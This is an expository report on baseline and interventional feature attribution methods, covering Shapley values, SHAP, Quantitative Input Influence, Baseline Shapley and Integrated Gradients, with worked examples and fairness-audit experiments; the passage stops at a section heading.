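# Measuring a Feature's Influence by Replacing It: Baseline and Interventional Attribution Methods

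## Feature attribution and the problem of removing a feature

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine learning model by assigning each input feature a number, its attribution, that represents the feature's share of that output. Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income, age, debts and years in employment and returns a credit score. The applicant or a regulator may ask how much of the score comes from the debts and how much from the age. A common approach is to replace a feature's value, run the model again and record how far the output moves. The result depends heavily on where the replacement value comes from, which can be one fixed comparison applicant, an applicant picked at random, or one picked at random among those who match the real applicant in the features that are not replaced.

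Mathematically, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of $n$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns a number. For a classifier the number is usually the score of one class, such as "will repay". The explained input is the particular $x$ whose output someone wants to divide up. Its attributions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ are additive if they sum to the difference between $f(x)$ and some comparison output $\phi_0$:

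$$f(x) - \phi_0 = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n$$

$\phi_0$ is typically the model's average output or its output for a chosen "baseline" input, such as an empty string for a text classifier (Merrick and Taly, 2019, *The Explanation Game*).

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) starts from a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$, where $\beta_i x_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ relative to $x_i = 0$. This comparison is easy to overlook because $\beta_i x_i$ seems the obvious measure of the feature's contribution. If the coefficient of age is 2, a forty-year-old gets 80 points for age relative to a newborn and 10 points relative to a thirty-five-year-old. Both figures are correct, but the reader needs to know the comparison to interpret either one.

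### Why something must stand in for a missing feature

Neural networks and large collections of decision trees don't have a single coefficient for each feature, so a natural way to measure a feature's influence is to remove it and see how the output changes. But most models need a value for every feature to produce an output, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing*, so removing a feature takes more than withholding its value. Entering zero doesn't solve the problem, because zero is also a value. In a credit model, for example, zero debt describes an applicant who has no debts and is therefore a good risk, rather than one whose debts are unknown.

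One could instead train a second model without the feature. An early method by a group at the University of Ljubljana trained a model for every subset of the features. This takes a lot of computation, since twenty features already have more than a million subsets. The predictions for the smaller subsets also come from models other than the one being explained. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, filled in the missing values rather than retraining.

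Most methods therefore keep the trained model and feed it stand-in values. Covert and colleagues counted 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features, with stand-ins ranging from zeros and grey pixels to random draws from the data. They also propose that a feature counts as removed only if the result depends solely on the values of the remaining features. Blurring part of a photograph fails this test because a large object, such as a mountain, can still be visible and affect the output.

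### Coalitions and the Shapley value

Even with a good stand-in, removing features one at a time can mislead. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the logical expression (1 OR 1), which equals 1. Hiding the first 1 leaves the result certain to be 1, so the first value seems irrelevant. The same is true of the second, so both values seem irrelevant even though the result depends on them. Hiding features in every combination solves this problem. The vocabulary for this approach comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how players who earn something together might share it.

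A coalition is a set $S$ of features that keep their values from the explained input while all the others take stand-in values. A value function $v$ gives the model's output, or average output, for each coalition. If $N$ is the set of all features, then $v(N) = f(x)$, since no feature is replaced, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the comparison output $\phi_0$. (Some authors, including Merrick and Taly, subtract $\phi_0$ from every $v(S)$ so that the empty coalition is worth zero. This doesn't change the attributions.) Chen and colleagues compare $v(S)$ to a company's profit for the day, which depends on which employees come to work. In this analogy, the problem is how to divide the profit among the employees when all of them come.

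The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, is one answer. Let the players arrive one at a time in random order, and credit each with the amount by which $v$ changes on that player's arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all $n!$ possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P) \right], \quad P = \text{the players who arrive before } i$$

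Many orders share the same $P$. A particular set $S$ makes up exactly the players before $i$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the orders, because the members of $S$ can arrive in any sequence among themselves and so can the players who come after $i$. Collecting these orders gives an equivalent formula that runs over every set $S$ without $i$, each with a weight $w_S$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_S \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big), \qquad w_S = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

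With three features, the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the two single-feature coalitions, and 1/3 for joining the coalition of the other two features, so each coalition size has the same total weight.

There are plenty of other ways to average, and the usual argument for this one is a uniqueness theorem. It rests on four axioms, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko set out for value functions with $v(\varnothing) = 0$. Without that restriction they are:

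- Efficiency: $\phi_1 + \dots + \phi_n = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The attributions account for the whole difference. (In any single order the successive changes add up to exactly this amount, so their average does too.)
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
- Dummy: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
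- Additivity: for any two value functions $v$ and $w$, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Shapley's original list had three, according to Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, because one axiom covered both efficiency and dummy. It requires that if only the members of some group $T$ ever make a difference to $v$, their shares add up to $v(T)$.

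The smallest interesting case is a product of two features. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, take (1, 1) as the explained input, and let a missing feature take its value from the baseline (0, 0). The output to divide is $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$. Keeping only feature 1 gives $f(1, 0) = 0$, and keeping only feature 2 gives $f(0, 1) = 0$. There are two orders of arrival:

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
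|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, then 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Removing one feature at a time from (1, 1) would have credited each with the full drop from 1 to 0, a total of 2 for a difference of 1. For (1 OR 1), that procedure gave neither feature any credit, whereas the Shapley value credits both. Štrumbelj and Kononenko let a hidden value be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average result is 3/4 with both values hidden and 1 otherwise, and each value receives 1/8.

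All four axioms concern $v$, but people care about $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) emphasize this difference in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Dummy guarantees zero attribution to any feature that never changes the value function, but one might reasonably want the same for any feature that never changes the model's output. This requirement has several names in the literature, and this report calls it the irrelevant-feature property. Whether a method has it depends on how the method builds $v$ from $f$, which the axioms don't specify.

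### Three value functions

Let $x_S$ be the values that stay, $\bar S$ the set of features that need stand-ins, and $X$ a random input from the data. Three constructions dominate the literature. With a fixed baseline $r$, the stand-ins are always the same:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

The marginal expectation averages the output over stand-ins from the data, with no regard to the values in $x_S$:

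$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \right]$$

The conditional expectation averages only over inputs that agree with the explained input on $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \right]$$

These three choices can give very different values even for the product of two features, $x_1 x_2$. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, and that both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. With the baseline (0, 0), the coalition that keeps only $x_1 = 1$ is worth 0. Under the marginal expectation, $x_2$ is replaced by 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the coalition is worth 1/2. Under the conditional expectation, $x_2$ must be 1 because $x_1$ is, so the coalition is worth 1.

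If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional expectations coincide for every coalition, because conditioning on $x_S$ does not change the distribution of the missing features. This leads to confusing differences in how papers classify methods. Sundararajan and Najmi describe Quantitative Input Influence, which draws every replacement value independently, as a conditional expectation over an artificial distribution. Merrick and Taly group it with the marginal expectation, as a method that breaks the link between kept and missing features. Both descriptions are accurate because all the features are independent under the artificial distribution.

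The word "marginal" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In game theory and economics, a player's marginal contribution is the extra amount $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ that the player adds by joining. In statistics, the marginal distribution of some variables is their distribution with all other variables ignored. Every Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, but only some use the marginal distribution. Others, for example, use conditional expectations. Chen and colleagues use the word in both senses within a few pages, as do most papers in this literature. Many authors avoid the confusion by writing "interventional" for the marginal expectation and "observational" for the conditional one.

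### From Shapley to SHAP

Shapley published his axioms in 1953, and they had nothing to do with statistical models. Statisticians later used the Shapley value to divide a regression's goodness of fit among its variables, which requires refitting the regression on each subset. The Ljubljana group applied the idea to single predictions in 2009. Its 2010 version drew replacements uniformly from the range of possible values, and *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) covered regression models as well as classifiers. Datta, Sen and Zick published Quantitative Input Influence in 2016. Lundberg and Lee (2016) built on the Ljubljana work in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, using what they called expectation Shapley values.

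The successor to that short paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), made the approach famous. It presented SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", together with a software package that became the best-known tool in the field. It defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of the conditional expectation. This expectation is hard to estimate because a data set may hold few or no inputs that agree with the explained input on several features at once. The paper therefore offered two optional assumptions to simplify the computation. If the features are independent, the conditional expectation becomes the marginal one. If the model is also linear, the marginal expectation becomes a single run of the model with every missing feature set to its average, which amounts to a fixed baseline. All three value functions appear in four consecutive lines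 of the paper, one as the definition and two as approximations to it.

Real features are rarely independent, yet the SHAP software computed the marginal expectation by default, as Covert and colleagues noted in 2020. A user with correlated data could therefore read the conditional definition in the paper and get marginal attributions from the package. The uniqueness theorem does not help in choosing between the two, because Lundberg and Lee prove it for a given rule for handling missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the axiomatic case for SHAP never covered the choice of conditional expectations. Some researchers looked for better estimates of the conditional expectation, while others argued that the marginal expectation, supposedly an approximation, was the better definition. More computing power cannot resolve this disagreement, because the two expectations are different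 quantities. Merrick and Taly computed both exactly for a toy hiring model with two yes-or-no features and still got different attributions.

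## Quantitative Input Influence: replacing an input with a random value

Suppose a moving company uses a model to decide which applicants to hire. The model receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, among other features, and it approves men more often than women. Men in the data can also lift more on average, so the model may rely on gender, or it may rely on lifting ability and ignore gender. The difference can matter in a discrimination case, because an American employer can defend the use of lifting ability as a business necessity. The correlation between gender and hiring isn't enough to tell which feature the model uses, since it would be present in either case.

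Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, built a family of measures for such questions. They assume the analyst has a data set of real inputs, can feed the model any input and can see every output, but can't necessarily look inside the model. A company auditing its own model has this access, and so does a regulator with the company's cooperation. The method is usually called QII, and the "input" in its name means a feature.

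### The precursor: counting changes in existing data

Two of the three authors had already tried to measure influence from a table of inputs and outputs alone. The measure of Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, looks for pairs of records that differ in a single feature and counts how often their outputs differ too. If $B$ is the set of records and $v(a)$ is the output for record $a$, either 0 or 1, the influence of feature $i$ is

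$$\chi_i = \sum_{a \in B} \; \sum_{b:\,(a_{-i},\,b) \in B} \left| v(a_{-i}, b) - v(a) \right|$$

where $(a_{-i}, b)$ is the record $a$ with feature $i$ set to $b$.

This works well when the experimenter controls the data. The 2015 study simulated 1,200 browser users, covering every combination of two genders, three age bands and two languages, and recorded the ads Google showed them on a news page. Under a version of the measure that compares whole lists of ads, language had an influence of 0.141, gender 0.124 and age 0.120. The ad that depended most on language was a Spanish ad shown only to the Spanish-language profiles.

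Ordinary data sets may contain no two people who match in everything but age. The sum is then empty and age gets zero influence, regardless of how the model uses it. The 2015 paper acknowledges in its conclusion that such pairs may be missing. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2019) later identified this as the reason the measure can report zero influence on real data. QII avoids the problem by changing a feature to create the missing records and running the model on them. However, as Sliwinski and colleagues note, the model may then have to classify nonsensical inputs, such as pregnant men.

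### Redrawing one feature

Let $X$ be a random input from the data and let $U$ be a second input, drawn independently from the same distribution. Write $X_{-i}U_i$ for the input $X$ with its value of feature $i$ replaced by the value from $U$. The analyst picks a quantity of interest $Q$, which is some number that describes the model's behavior, such as the share of women it approves. The influence of feature $i$ on $Q$ is the difference that the replacement makes:

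$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

Datta and colleagues call this unary influence because it changes one feature at a time. In their version of the moving company example, the model approves 20% of women. When the analyst gives every woman in the data a random gender and reruns the model, the approval rate stays the same, so gender has no influence on it. Random values for lifting ability raise women's hiring by 20%. The model therefore relies on lifting ability, and its influence is negative because the women's real values lower their approval rate.

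The random lifting scores must come from the whole pool of applicants, including men. If the analyst instead drew each woman's new score from applicants who match her in every other feature, including gender, the distribution of the women's features would stay the same. Their approval rate would not change, so lifting ability would appear to have no influence on it, even if it were the only feature the model used.

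The definition extends easily to models that return a number. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) applies it to predicted film ratings, where the influence of a feature is the average of $f(x) - f(x_{-i}u_i)$ over random values $u_i$. Permutation importance is an older, related method that shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures the loss of accuracy. Datta and colleagues point out that shuffling amounts to drawing the feature independently of the rest. Unlike QII, which needs only the model's outputs, permutation importance also needs the correct answers.

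### Individuals, groups and disparities

Much of the method's flexibility comes from the choice of $Q$. To explain one person's outcome, $Q$ is the probability that the classifier $c$ says yes given that $X = x$. Without replacement this is simply 1 or 0. With replacement, it is the share of random draws for which the classifier says yes. A variant records whether the answer changes, in either direction:

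$$\iota(i) = \Pr\left( c(x_{-i}U_i) \neq c(x) \right)$$

This is the probability that feature $i$ is pivotal, a term from voting theory for a voter whose vote decides the result. Its average over the population measures the feature's overall importance.

For a group, $Q$ is the share of its members who receive a positive decision. Membership depends on the original record, so a woman still counts as a woman after the analyst overwrites her gender field.

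The most elaborate choice is the disparity between a group and everyone else. Under the "80% rule" in American employment practice, the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for others. This ratio becomes unstable when few people are selected, so Datta and colleagues use the absolute difference between the two rates instead. A feature has positive influence on the disparity if randomizing it narrows the gap. In the moving company example, randomizing lifting ability would narrow the gap and randomizing gender would not. This identifies lifting ability as a proxy, meaning a feature associated with gender through which the model produces unequal results. Conditional methods, by contrast, can attribute influence to gender itself. Datta and colleagues deliberately leave open the legal or moral question of whether the company may use the proxy.

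### Redrawing several features at once

If a classifier outputs yes only for people who are old and have a high income, both unary influences are zero for a young person with a low income, as in the (1 OR 1) example. Redrawing age alone leaves the income low, and redrawing income alone leaves the person young, so the output is always no.

This happens with real data too. Datta and colleagues computed unary influences for 19,537 people in Adult, a standard benchmark that uses US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of them, every feature had zero influence. Running the model on new inputs solved the problem of missing pairs, but changing one feature was usually not enough to alter the classification.

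The solution is again to replace features in sets. The influence of a set $S$ is

$$\iota(S) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-S}U_S)$$

where all the values in $U_S$ come from the same random record. The new values therefore keep their correlations with each other and lose only their correlations with the features that stay, although later accounts, including that of Merrick and Taly, have QII drawing each feature separately. The marginal influence of feature $i$ over a set $S$ is what changes when $i$ joins the features already redrawn:

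$$\iota(i, S) = \iota(S \cup \{i\}) - \iota(S)$$

A feature's marginal influence can vary a lot with $S$. In the example, age has no marginal influence while the person's low income is fixed, but has some once income is random. QII therefore averages the marginal influences with the Shapley value, using $\iota$ as the value function. If half the population is old and half has a high income, independently of age, then redrawing both features gives a yes a quarter of the time. The pair's influence is $0 - 1/4 = -1/4$, and each feature receives $-1/8$. The negative sign means that being young and having a low income both count against a yes.

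For the pivotal version of $Q$, the Shapley values add up to $\Pr(c(X) \neq c(x))$, the share of people whom the model classifies differently from the person in question. If a model rejects nearly everyone, a rejected applicant's features have little total influence, which makes sense because almost any other applicant would also have been rejected.

### Features lost and features kept

The value functions in the previous section gave the output when the features in $S$ are kept. The QII game instead counts what is lost when the features in $S$ are replaced. To compare them, let $k(S)$ be the value of $Q$ when only the features in $S$ keep their values. Then

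$$\iota(S) = k(N) - k(N \setminus S)$$

Game theorists call $\iota$ the dual of $k$, and *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) defines the dual in the same way. The two games assign different values to most coalitions but have the same Shapley values.

To see why, take any order of the features and suppose that those in $P$ have lost their values and $i$ is next. The credit for $i$ is

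$$\iota(P \cup \{i\}) - \iota(P) = k(N \setminus P) - k(N \setminus (P \cup \{i\}))$$

The right-hand side is also the credit that $i$ receives in the game of kept features when it joins the features outside $P \cup \{i\}$. These are exactly the features that come after $i$ in the order, so they come before $i$ when the order is reversed. Each order in one game thus gives the same credits as the reversed order in the other game. The Shapley value averages over all orders, and reversing every order gives the same set of orders, so the averages are equal.

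The credits for the young person with a low income show the match:

| Order | Age, when lost | Income, when lost | Age, when kept | Income, when kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, then income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Income, then age | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Average | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

QII's Shapley values for an individual outcome are therefore the same as those of the marginal expectation. This equality is well known in the study of voting, where it is called self-duality. A voter's power according to the Shapley value is the same whether it is computed from the coalitions that can pass a proposal or from those that can block it. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) uses self-duality as an axiom. The transfer axiom, which is the counterpart of additivity for voting games, then only needs to hold for games in which no player has a veto.

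### Monotonicity in place of additivity

Datta and colleagues find three of Shapley's axioms natural for influence but reject additivity as a justification. Additivity would imply that multiplying $Q$ by a constant multiplies every influence by the same constant, which they consider hard to defend. This objection is not very convincing, since one would expect a price model's attributions in cents to be a hundred times those in dollars. The Shapley value also scales this way whichever axioms one uses to derive it.

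A more substantial reason to be wary is an earlier result by Datta, Datta and colleagues, who proved in 2015 that additivity, together with their versions of symmetry and dummy, forces every influence to be zero. Their symmetry axiom covers a feature's values as well as the features themselves, so renaming "male" and "female" must not change the influence of gender. By symmetry, feature $i$ has the same influence $q$ in every data set where exactly one possible record has output 1. If we add together the data sets whose special records differ only in feature $i$, the output no longer depends on $i$, so by dummy its influence must be zero. By additivity, its influence is also $q$ times the number of values that $i$ can take, so $q = 0$. Every data set is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so all influences are zero. The result does not apply to the QII game because its features are either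 kept or replaced, and no axiom requires influence to stay the same when those two states are swapped.

QII replaces additivity with monotonicity, an axiom that the economist Peyton Young proposed in 1985. Under this axiom, if a feature's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large in one game as in another, its influence in the first game must be at least as large too. For example, if gender consistently had a larger effect on the first of a person's two loan applications, the report on that application should give gender the larger influence. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency.

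Pintér's proof shows how these axioms determine a player's value without additivity. The only consequence of monotonicity it uses is that a player who makes identical contributions in two games must receive the same value in both. The following example uses two other games, $w$ and $z$, to find player 2's value in game $v$.

| Coalition | $v$ | $w$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
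| {1, 2} | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The players in $z$ are interchangeable, so each receives 1. Player 3 makes the same contributions in $w$ as in $z$, so it also receives 1 in $w$. That leaves 3 for players 1 and 2, who are interchangeable in $w$ and get 3/2 each. Player 2 makes the same contributions in $v$ as in $w$, so it receives 3/2 in $v$. The formula for the Shapley value gives the same answer.

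### Experiments on income and arrests

Datta and colleagues used Adult and a second data set, from a long-running survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984, in their experiments. The second task was to predict whether a person had a history of arrests from age, gender, race, region, drug use and smoking. Datta and colleagues trained the models themselves, and both applications were hypothetical.

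The first experiment tested whether the measure can separate use from correlation. The authors trained each type of classifier twice, once with gender among the features and once without it, and compared QII with several measures of association between gender and the output. The results for logistic regression, a linear classifier, were:

| Measure for gender | Adult, with gender | Adult, without | Arrests, with gender | Arrests, without |
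|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Group disparity | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.298 | 0.301 |
| Average QII | 0.036 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |

The zeros are true by construction, since changing a field that a model never receives can't change its output, but the other measures barely changed either. On Adult, correlation fell by only 0.003 when the model lost access to gender, and the disparity between men and women grew slightly. An auditor who saw only these two figures could not have told the models apart. Zero QII for gender also doesn't rule out a large gap between men and women, because the model can reproduce the gap from other features.

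For a tree-based classifier on Adult, marital status had the largest average influence on individual outcomes, followed by occupation, relationship (a person's role in the household) and capital gain. Marital status also had more influence on disparity between the sexes than sex itself did. Randomizing marital status narrowed the gap by 0.09, while randomizing sex narrowed it by 0.07. (These are positive influences under the definition above, although the paper's text calls them negative.) Using a correlated feature can also reduce disparity. In the arrests data, randomizing drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08.

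None of these figures has a known correct value, so "Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence" also tests the measure on a case with a controlled amount of discrimination. ZIP codes were assigned at random to the people in the data, and a fraction of the codes were declared discriminatory. Every member of the protected group in those ZIP codes automatically got a negative outcome. As the fraction grew, the influence of sex in the Adult dataset rose almost linearly. The influence of marital status fell, because it now decided the outcome for fewer people. The measure thus tracked the amount of discrimination, at least for a blunt rule that acts directly on the protected attribute.

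QII can also produce a report for one person. The first example is "Mr. X", a 23-year-old from Vietnam who works in craft and repair, left school in 11th grade and has never married. A decision forest, which combines many decision trees, classified him as a low earner despite his reported capital gains of $14,344. Only 2.1% of people in the data with gains above $10,000 have low incomes, so he might suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason. According to his Shapley values, the main influences towards the negative outcome were marital status, relationship and education. This is a specific answer about the model, but the experiment doesn't test whether people like Mr. X would understand the report or do anything useful with it.

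### Sampling, run times and privacy

The true distribution of inputs is unknown, so QII uses the data set in its place. For one person and one set $S$, the exact calculation substitutes the values of $S$ from every record in turn and averages the outputs. For a group, it pairs every member with every record, which for the roughly 31,000 records in Adult can mean hundreds of millions of runs. The authors therefore average over a random sample instead. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says that an average of outputs between 0 and 1 is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of samples satisfies

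$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the data set. About 18,400 samples are enough to keep the error within 0.01 with 95% probability, and Datta and colleagues used 37,000. Shapley values need a further approximation, because Adult's 13 features have 8,192 subsets. Random sampling works here too, because the set influences are bounded.

With 37,000 samples per computation on an ordinary computer with 4 GB of memory, the run times in seconds were:

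| Computation | Logistic regression | Kernel SVM | Decision tree | Decision forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on group disparity | 0.56 | 234.93 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Average unary influence | 0.85 | 322.82 | 0.77 | 1.12 |
| Shapley values for one person | 6.85 | 2,522.3 | 7.78 | 9.30 |

Most of these are fast enough for a developer to use interactively, but the kernel support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that compares each input with many stored examples, took 42 minutes to produce a single personal report. The time QII takes therefore depends mainly on how long the model takes to run, which matters more for today's large models than it did for the small ones in this test.

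Reports based on other people's records could also leak information about them. The paper addresses this with differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide whether any one record is in the data. For one person's outcome, a single record can shift an estimate by at most one divided by the number of records, so a little noise is enough. Disparities involving small groups are harder to protect. For the two smallest racial categories in Adult, with 311 and 271 people, the noise exceeded the paper's limit of 0.005 in 8% and 13% of cases.

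### Other choices within the framework

Datta and colleagues present QII as a schema with four parts that the analyst can vary: the quantity of interest, the distribution of the replacement values, the way of measuring the difference, and the method of averaging over sets. A decade later, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a checklist of ten items for researchers to report.

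The analyst can measure the difference in ways other than subtraction, such as a distance between distributions when the model returns a probability distribution. The Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, is one alternative to the Shapley value. It gives equal weight to every subset of the other features, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size. With 13 features, sets of five, six or seven others therefore receive 61% of the weight in the Banzhaf index and 23% in the Shapley value. Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values need not add up to the total influence. "Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence" suggests the Banzhaf index when large sets of features are likely to matter most, and the Shapley value when small sets may have significant effects.

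Instead of drawing replacement values at random, the analyst can take them all from one default input, which then serves as a fixed baseline. The paper recommends this for explaining why the model treated person A differently from person B, with person B's features as the replacements.

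## A single baseline: Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients

With a fixed baseline $r$, the value function is $v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$, and Sundararajan and Najmi call its Shapley values Baseline Shapley. These values sum to $f(x) - f(r)$. The method needs no data beyond the explained input and the baseline, and it works for any model that returns a number.

Baseline Shapley gives zero attribution to any feature the model ignores, because switching such a feature never changes the output. Shapley values based on conditional expectations lack this irrelevant-feature property. Sundararajan and Najmi compared the two methods on a linear model of diabetes progression, built from the records of 442 patients, in which seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero. Baseline Shapley gave those seven features zero attribution, and the conditional version did not.

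### Adding up gradients

Neural networks make another approach possible, because software can quickly compute their gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. In a linear model this rate is the feature's coefficient, so multiplying it by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the feature's contribution to the change in output. The same calculation can fail in a network whose output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so with a baseline of 0 the feature would get no credit, even though it caused the entire change in output.

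Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the explained input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r + t(x - r)\big)\, dt$$

In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature an attribution of 1, the full change in output. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(r)$ because integrating a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change.

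In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points. They recommend checking that the attributions add up correctly and using more points if they don't. Integrated Gradients doesn't work for decision trees because their outputs change in jumps.

One of their tests exposed a flaw in a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a particular biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions even though they had different neighbors. The network didn't fully combine atom features with atom-pair features, so it couldn't distinguish these atoms.

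### The edges of a box and its diagonal

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both attribute the change in output along routes from the baseline to the explained input. With two features, these inputs are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the other two corners are the mixed inputs. Each order of switching the features from their baseline values to their explained values is a route along the edges, and a feature gets credit for the change in output along the edge where it switches. With $n$ features, the rectangle becomes an $n$-dimensional box with $n!$ such routes, and Baseline Shapley averages each feature's credit over all of them. Integrated Gradients uses only the diagonal route, along which all the features change at once. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, similarly describe interventional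 Shapley values as integration along $n!$ paths.

Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with the cube of a sum, $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, at (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0). To make this concrete, suppose $f$ is a risk score that depends on a person's total debt, and the person owes 5 thousand dollars to a bank and 1 thousand to a shop. Compared with someone who has no debts, there are 216 points to divide:

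| Route | Bank debt | Shop debt |
|---|---|---|
| Bank first, then shop | 125 | 91 |
| Shop first, then bank | 215 | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley (average of the two) | 170 | 46 |
| Integrated Gradients (diagonal) | 180 | 36 |

On the diagonal, the total debt is $6t$, and the gradient for each feature is $3(6t)^2 = 108t^2$. The gradient averages 36 between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, so every thousand dollars of debt gets 36 points, regardless of whom the person owes.

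Sundararajan and Najmi also show how to turn Baseline Shapley into Integrated Gradients. They split each feature's move from baseline to explained value into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and apply the Shapley value to all of them. The routes are now staircases through a grid inside the box. Since the order of the steps is random, about half of each feature's steps have usually happened by the halfway point, and a typical staircase stays closer to the diagonal as $m$ grows. For a smooth function, the attributions converge to those of Integrated Gradients.

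In the debt example, this happens quickly. With two steps per debt there are six equally likely staircases, which give the bank debt 125, 155, 166.25, 188.75, 200 and 215 points. The average is 175, halfway between the two methods' results. With $m$ steps per debt, the average is $180 - 10/m$ points, so ten steps give 179.

Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) connect the methods in a different way in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*. They put the features in random order and move them in groups, each group along a diagonal. Groups of one feature give Baseline Shapley, and a single group of all the features gives Integrated Gradients.

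### When only the smaller value matters

The methods differ more on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Between the same two points, (0, 0) and (5, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line between them, the output always equals feature 2, so Integrated Gradients attributes 0 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2. Baseline Shapley instead uses the mixed inputs (5, 0) and (0, 1), where the output is 0. Whichever feature is changed second therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2.

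Sundararajan and Najmi's February 2020 preprint instead gives Baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for this case, which do not follow from the paper's own definition. They are the Shapley values of a different game, in which a missing feature is left out of the minimum instead of being set to 0. Feature 1 alone then gives an output of 5, and adding feature 2 lowers it to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had already given the correct answer of 1/2 each for a similar case, with the explained input (1, 3).

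Neither paper says which answer is better. Integrated Gradients identifies the feature that limits the output, which is useful if the reader wants to know what to change. But it can be unstable. It gives all the credit to feature 2 at (1.01, 1) and all the credit to feature 1 at (0.99, 1), and it is undefined at (1, 1) because the minimum has no gradient where its arguments are equal. Baseline Shapley gives each feature almost exactly 1/2 in all three cases. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that functions of this kind, which are common in neural networks, can make Integrated Gradients very sensitive to small changes in the input being explained.

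### The axioms that separate the methods

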